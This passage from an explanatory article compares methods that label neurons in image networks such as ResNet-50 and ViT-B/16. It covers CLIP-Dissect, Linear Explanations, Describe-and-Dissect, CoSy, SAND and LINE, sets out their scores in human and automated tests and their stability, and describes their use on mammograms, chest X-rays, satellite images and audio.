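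Both versions cover 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Three of the five methods come from Weng's lab: CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations (which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, limited to one concept in this comparison) and Describe-and-Dissect (which writes free text using language models). The other two are INVERT, which picks its labels from a dataset of labelled images, and MAIA, an AI agent that experiments with images before it describes a neuron. The table gives the scores from the 2026 version. The last column uses only the raters' answers, without SigLIP's estimate.

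| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Average | Average, raters' answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

In 2025 the averages were 0.195 for Linear Explanations, 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.125 for MAIA, 0.122 for INVERT and 0.120 for Describe-and-Dissect. They aren't directly comparable with the new averages because they mix scores with and without SigLIP's estimate. Linear Explanations ranks first and CLIP-Dissect second in both versions.

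All of these scores are low. A correlation of 0.146 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and even 0.213 accounts for less than 5%, so knowing the label is little help in predicting how strongly the neuron will respond to a given image. Rating errors are probably one reason the scores are low. Another is that each neuron is allowed only one concept. In an automated version of the test, where SigLIP judges every image, the score for Linear Explanations on ResNet-50 rises from 0.241 to 0.377 when the method can combine several concepts.

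CLIP-Dissect's second place is uncertain, because INVERT is slightly ahead on ResNet-50 and the differences between the two methods on both networks are small compared with their margins of error. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant when SigLIP's estimate is included, but not with the raters' answers alone (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16). Including the estimate may favour Linear Explanations, which itself learns from SigLIP.

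The lab left Network Dissection and MILAN out of the human study because they did poorly in the automated test. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored 0.124 and MILAN 0.092, against 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect. On ViT-B/16 they scored 0.034 and 0.019, against 0.185. Both methods need a grid of activations, which these transformer neurons don't have, so the lab filled a grid with copies of a single number. The lab also notes that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, which suit Broden's concepts.

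*Beyond Top Activations* also tests the labels in practice. For each class in a new dataset, the lab found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well it detected the class using AUC, the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random other image. Chance is 0.5. Neurons chosen with CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.763 on CIFAR-10, 0.727 on CIFAR-100 and 0.726 on Places365. Those chosen with Linear Explanations averaged 0.787, 0.746 and 0.727. So labels with low correlation scores can still help someone find a relevant neuron, though usually not a reliable detector.

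### Images generated from the label

Another approach, which Kopf and colleagues introduced with CoSy, starts from the label and checks whether it predicts what activates the neuron. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the label, typically 50, from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The network processes these pictures along with ordinary photographs. The AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does.

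Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output neurons. The true class names scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random names 0.44 to 0.49, so the measure distinguishes correct labels from arbitrary ones. They then compared three methods on six networks, using 50 random neurons from a late hidden layer of each.

| Network | Training images | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
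| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

MILAN scores close to chance, but this may be partly because of the test, since an image generator can do little with labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". CLIP-Dissect and INVERT differ widely only on the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINO, and each scores higher on one of them.

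Kopf and two other CoSy authors also developed INVERT, which selects labels by their AUC on real images. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour INVERT in the comparison. On their second measure, the difference in average activation between generated and ordinary images, CLIP-Dissect leads on five of the six networks. However, they added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's usual 20,000 words. The scores are therefore for CLIP-Dissect with a better word list than its default, and the class names probably help most in late layers like these.

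The same method can get an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.14 on the same kind of layer because CoSy only tests whether images of the concept activate the neuron, not what else activates it. Pictures generated from "dog" would activate the pet neuron just as strongly as pictures generated from "pet", so the label "dog" would score just as well despite leaving out cats. The sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues confirm this weakness. When they erased half of a concept's marks, CoSy's AUC dropped for only 53% of the real neurons and its second measure for 60%. Tests with generated images thus favour labels that are too narrow, unlike ratings of top-activating images, which favour ones that are too broad.

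Kopf and colleagues also found that scores are lower in the earlier layers of ResNet-18, whereas human raters had rated the first convolutional layer highest. The two findings are compatible because CoSy's comparison leaves out that layer and starts at block 1. Among the four blocks, the human raters also rated the last one highest.

### Rerunning the method on resampled images

A neuron's label should not depend on which photographs are in the probing set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng tested this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They drew 100 probing sets of the same size from the original, sampling images at random with replacement, so each set left out about 37% of the original images and repeated some of the others. They ran CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on every set and recorded how often each neuron received its most frequent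 label. Both methods appear to have used Broden's images and concepts.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, runs with the top label | Network Dissection, runs with the top label | CLIP-Dissect, labels needed to cover 90% of runs | Network Dissection, labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

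On average, between a third and a half of CLIP-Dissect's runs disagree with the most common label. Some of these disagreements are harmless because the labels have related meanings. When the researchers varied the number of probing images from 100 to 50,000, one neuron's label changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then to "signage". Each of these changes counts as much as a change from "signage" to "python" would.

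Yan, Oikarinen and Weng suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the position of the neuron's response within the image. This is plausible for ResNet-50, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection is much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. Network Dissection also doesn't support transformers, so the result for ViT-B/16 depends on a workaround in which the researchers rebuilt a grid of activations from the network's image patches.

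Repeating the test takes little extra computation because CLIP and the network need to process each image only once. On ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took about 30% longer than a single run. Users can therefore get a short list of candidate labels for each neuron instead of just one. But labels that agree between runs can still be wrong. Network Dissection was most consistent on ViT-B/16, where its labels had a correlation score of only 0.034 in the automated test.

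## Reception, later methods and uses in other fields

Oikarinen and Weng first presented CLIP-Dissect as a workshop poster at ICLR in 2022. A year later they gave an oral presentation at the main conference, which listed their paper in its top 25%. Since then the method has mostly served as a baseline. Kopf and colleagues, Ji and colleagues and the developers of its main successors all compared their results with its labels. It suits this role because it needs no training and labels thousands of neurons in minutes. But each group chooses its own concept set. Kopf and colleagues added class names to the default words, Ji and colleagues used a list of 3,000 words, and a later group removed the class names. CLIP-Dissect's scores therefore differ between papers partly because of the concept set rather than the method.

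Oikarinen and Weng named three limits of their method. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a neuron responds, it works only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and simple terms can't describe every neuron, especially one that does different things at different activation levels. Most later methods address one of these limits.

### Using the location of the response

CLIP-Dissect can mislabel neurons because it ignores where in an image they respond. It gave the labels "zebra" and "underwater" to neurons that probably respond to stripes and to blue. CLIP scores the whole picture, so an object that usually appears with a simple pattern can score higher than the pattern itself. In the worst case that Oikarinen and Weng report, CLIP-Dissect entirely missed that a first-layer neuron in ResNet-152 responds to white backgrounds. But location isn't always necessary, since CLIP-Dissect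 recognised that another early neuron responds to text, while MILAN, which uses location, did not.

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), also from Weng's lab, covers up the parts of each image to which the neuron does not respond. CLIP then matches only the active region with a concept. If a neuron responds to a zebra's stripes, the mask can hide the grass around the animal. The list of possible labels has more than 190,000 entries of up to four words, taken from product descriptions and image captions.

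Srinivas and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures of each one and measuring what share activated the neuron as strongly as its top 0.1% of images. The table gives the average share for ResNet-50.

| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| Block 2 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| Block 3 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
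| Block 4 (last hidden) | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.381 |

SAND leads everywhere, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is largest in the last hidden block, whereas Oikarinen and Weng linked the location problem to simple patterns in early layers. Perhaps masking also helps with objects, because a photograph of an object usually contains other things. The longer list of labels may also contribute. Like CoSy, the test does not penalise labels for being too narrow.

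### Describing a neuron in more than one word

Users can include phrases in CLIP-Dissect's concept set, but they have to come up with the phrases themselves. Oikarinen and Weng tried to build phrases automatically by taking the 100 best words for a neuron and testing them in pairs. They called the first results promising, but the search was slow and inconsistent. Other researchers join concepts with logical operators, as in "cat OR dog". This approach has relied on images labeled by humans. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) set out to remove that requirement in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*.

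Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, does without a list. It has three steps:

1. It adds crops of the regions to which the neuron responds to the probing images, so that both whole scenes and details can count.
2. An image-captioning model describes the images and crops that activate the neuron most. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then summarises what the captions have in common in five candidate descriptions.
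3. An image generator draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the network processes them. The winning candidate is the one whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and also resemble its top-activating images.

Bai and colleagues tested the result on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 200 neurons from each of the four blocks of ResNet-50 and 50 from each block of ResNet-18. For each neuron, workers saw the ten images that activated it most, rated four labels from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

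| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, ResNet-50 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| Average rating, ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-18 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

The last step contributes little to this. In a smaller test, using the first candidate instead lowered the average rating from 3.97 to 3.84. Free text also matters less for output neurons. When Bai and colleagues replaced the captions with single words that CLIP chose from the 20,000 common words, the similarity to the correct class names fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. CLIP-Dissect had scored 0.523 with the same words and probing images. Class names are short, so free text probably helps more in the middle layers, where Bai and colleagues found that single words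 limited the descriptions.

### Explaining weaker activations

SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from those images. They set the activation of each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

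On average, the 100 top-activating images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. They are only 0.2% of the images, so each matters about seven or eight times as much as an average one, but nearly all of the effect comes from the rest. Even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%. Some neurons also respond to different things at different activation levels. One neuron in the last hidden block responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label based on its top images leaves out the animals.

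Linear Explanations therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts the activation on an image x as

predicted activation = 3 · p(dog|x) + 2 · p(cat|x)

Here p(dog|x) is the probability that image x shows a dog. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, whose scores the method adjusts to match human labels. SigLIP scores each concept separately, so one image can score highly for both "dog" and "cat". SoftWPMI uses a softmax, in which the probabilities of all concepts sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

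The method first fits a weight for each concept on 70% of the probing images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the concept that most improves the prediction, and stops when the gain becomes too small or the explanation has ten concepts. In the 2025 comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, its explanations with SigLIP averaged 4.7 concepts for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for ViT-B/16.

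The table gives the average correlation scores in the original test, with a second SigLIP model judging which concepts each unseen image shows.

| Network | Training images | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.187 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.221 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.230 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.172 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.218 |

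Linear Explanations scores about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect on the first four networks and four times as high on the fifth. Most of the gain on ResNet-50 comes from allowing several concepts, since Linear Explanations scores 0.241 there when limited to one. It could also have benefited from sharing a model family with the judge, but Oikarinen and Weng found the same pattern with a judge from another family.

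In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the prediction was no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Linear Explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022, which leaves much of the neurons' behavior unexplained. Linear Explanations is also slower, taking about four seconds per neuron, while CLIP-Dissect takes a small fraction of a second.

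### Searching for a label with generated images

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, search for a label by trial and error. Their method, developed mainly at Warsaw University of Technology, begins with ten ImageNet class names: the five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random ones. It then repeats the following loop ten times:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sees the labels tried so far with their scores and proposes a new one.
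2. An image generator draws five pictures of the new label.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score.

At the end, the language model proposes one more label that generalises the best three, and the method returns the highest-scoring label. For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than the final generalisation, "table-based exercise".

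Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. They measured CoSy's AUC and the correlation between each neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for its label.

| Network | Training images | AUC, LINE | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
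| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

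LINE has the highest AUC on every network, but it chooses labels using almost the same signal that the AUC measures. It keeps the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and CoSy checks whether generated pictures of that label activate the neuron. Both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'. LINE also beats CLIP-Dissect on the correlation scores, which avoid this circularity because they involve no generated images.

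The difference in candidate words probably explains part of the AUC gap. LINE starts from ImageNet's class names, while CLIP-Dissect had only its 20,000 common words. When Kopf and colleagues added class names to those words, CLIP-Dissect reached 0.95 on ResNet-50, close to LINE's 0.97, although they tested different neurons. The gap is also smaller on the two networks trained on Places365, where ImageNet's names help less. LINE chooses a label proposed by its language model for only about 25% of neurons. For the others, it returns one of the class names it started with.

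Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the labelled object. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of two neurons to almost zero. This is more direct evidence that a neuron's activation depends on what its label names, but the editing sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture.

### Conflicting results for Describe-and-Dissect

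Workers in the study by Bai and colleagues clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect, but Describe-and-Dissect did worse than CLIP-Dissect in the 2025 crowdsourced study, which used correlation. Both methods and both studies come from Weng's lab, so rivalry between labs can't explain the difference. The table shows these results alongside those from the LINE paper.

| Test | Network | Measure | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
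|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect's own study | ResNet-50, four blocks | Rating of ten top images (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Crowdsourced study, 2025 | ResNet-50, last block | Correlation, raters' answers alone | 0.150 | 0.158 |
| Crowdsourced study, 2025 | ViT-B/16, late layer | Correlation, raters' answers alone | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Automated test, 2025 | ResNet-50, last block | Correlation, judged by SigLIP | 0.190 | 0.153 |
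| Automated test, 2025 | ViT-B/16, late layer | Correlation, judged by SigLIP | 0.185 | 0.105 |
| LINE paper | ResNet-50, last block | Correlation with SigLIP's score | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| LINE paper | ViT-B/16, late layer | Correlation with SigLIP's score | 0.007 | 0.008 |

Much of the conflict between the two human studies disappears when their results are compared network by network. On ResNet-50, the difference between the two methods in the crowdsourced study is well within the margin of error. Describe-and-Dissect falls far behind only on the transformer, and Bai and colleagues did not include a transformer in their human study. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in the Describe-and-Dissect code that crops images for transformers. If Weng's lab ran the same code, the bug may have lowered the scores in 2025 as well.

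The measures differ too, and a detailed description can fit the top-activating images very well but not the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Describe-and-Dissect does worse on correlation because its descriptions are too specific and vary more in quality. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low AUC to descriptions that are too broad, such as "various perched creatures", and blame the cropping. Neither group tested its explanation. The human studies also cover different layers. Bai and colleagues averaged over four blocks, including the middle ones, where single words are most limiting, while the later tests in the table used only late layers.

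The change of language model is a less likely cause. The 2025 study replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 to save money, but Bai and colleagues had already found that the older Llama 2 did at least as well.

The two automated tests disagree about ResNet-50, although both compare activations with SigLIP's output on the same kind of photographs. CLIP-Dissect's score is almost six times as high in one as in the other. One possible reason is how each group used SigLIP. Weng's lab converts its output into a probability, which should be close to zero for most irrelevant images. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe correlating activations with the similarity between label and image. If they left out the conversion, small differences among thousands of irrelevant images would affect the result, a weakness that plain cosine similarity also seems to have in CLIP-Dissect. On present evidence, Describe-and-Dissect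 gives better descriptions of a convolutional neuron's strongest activations, but not clearly better predictions of its overall behaviour.

### Uses in other fields

Some researchers have used the method to build or study networks for ordinary photographs. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues reversed it by choosing the concepts first and then training new neurons to match CLIP's scores for them, so each neuron's role is known from the start. Dorszewski and colleagues applied the original method to vision transformers and found mainly colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and animals in the later ones.

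CLIP-Dissect is harder to apply to specialised images because its labels depend on how well CLIP represents them. Oikarinen and Weng noted that it might fail on astronomical images, for example, and proposed replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) does this for breast X-rays, using a model trained on mammograms and their reports. Networks trained on mammograms had more neurons with clinically relevant labels than networks trained on general images. Further training for a single diagnostic task strengthened some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, and weakened others, such as breast density.

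Srinivas and colleagues applied SAND to a network for chest X-rays, with possible labels from medical datasets and a language model. Some labels agreed with the diagnoses that their neurons support. For example, a neuron labelled "Enlarged heart silhouette" feeds strongly into the output for an enlarged heart. Other labels did not agree, such as one about abdominal contents in the chest, given to a neuron that contributes to the output for a collapsed lung. No correct label is known for the hidden neuron, so the mismatch could mean that the label is wrong or that the network relies on something it shouldn't.

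Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with satellite images. They used Describe-and-Dissect to label the neurons of a ResNet-50 that sorts such images into ten types of land cover, then removed neurons according to their labels. In the last hidden block, 42% of the neurons had labels about fishing. Removing them changed neither the overall accuracy of 95.26% nor the accuracy for any type of land cover. These neurons may hardly respond to satellite images, in which case the label "fishing" reflects the other photographs in the probing set more than the network's task.

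Another 30% of the neurons had labels about pink or purple, and removing them cut the accuracy to 24.33%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a spurious link between these colours and certain types of land. But if the fishing neurons do nothing, the pink and purple ones make up about half of the layer's remaining neurons, and removing that many could lower accuracy by a similar amount whatever their labels. The study did not compare this result with removing an equal number of other working neurons from this network.

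*AND* (2024), short for Audio Network Dissection, extends neuron labelling to networks that recognise sounds. It collects the audio clips that activate a neuron most and has a language model summarise what they have in common, much as Describe-and-Dissect does with captions. The labels suggest that these networks tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features more than by using abstract concepts. *AND* also explores making a network forget a particular kind of sound by removing neurons based on their labels.
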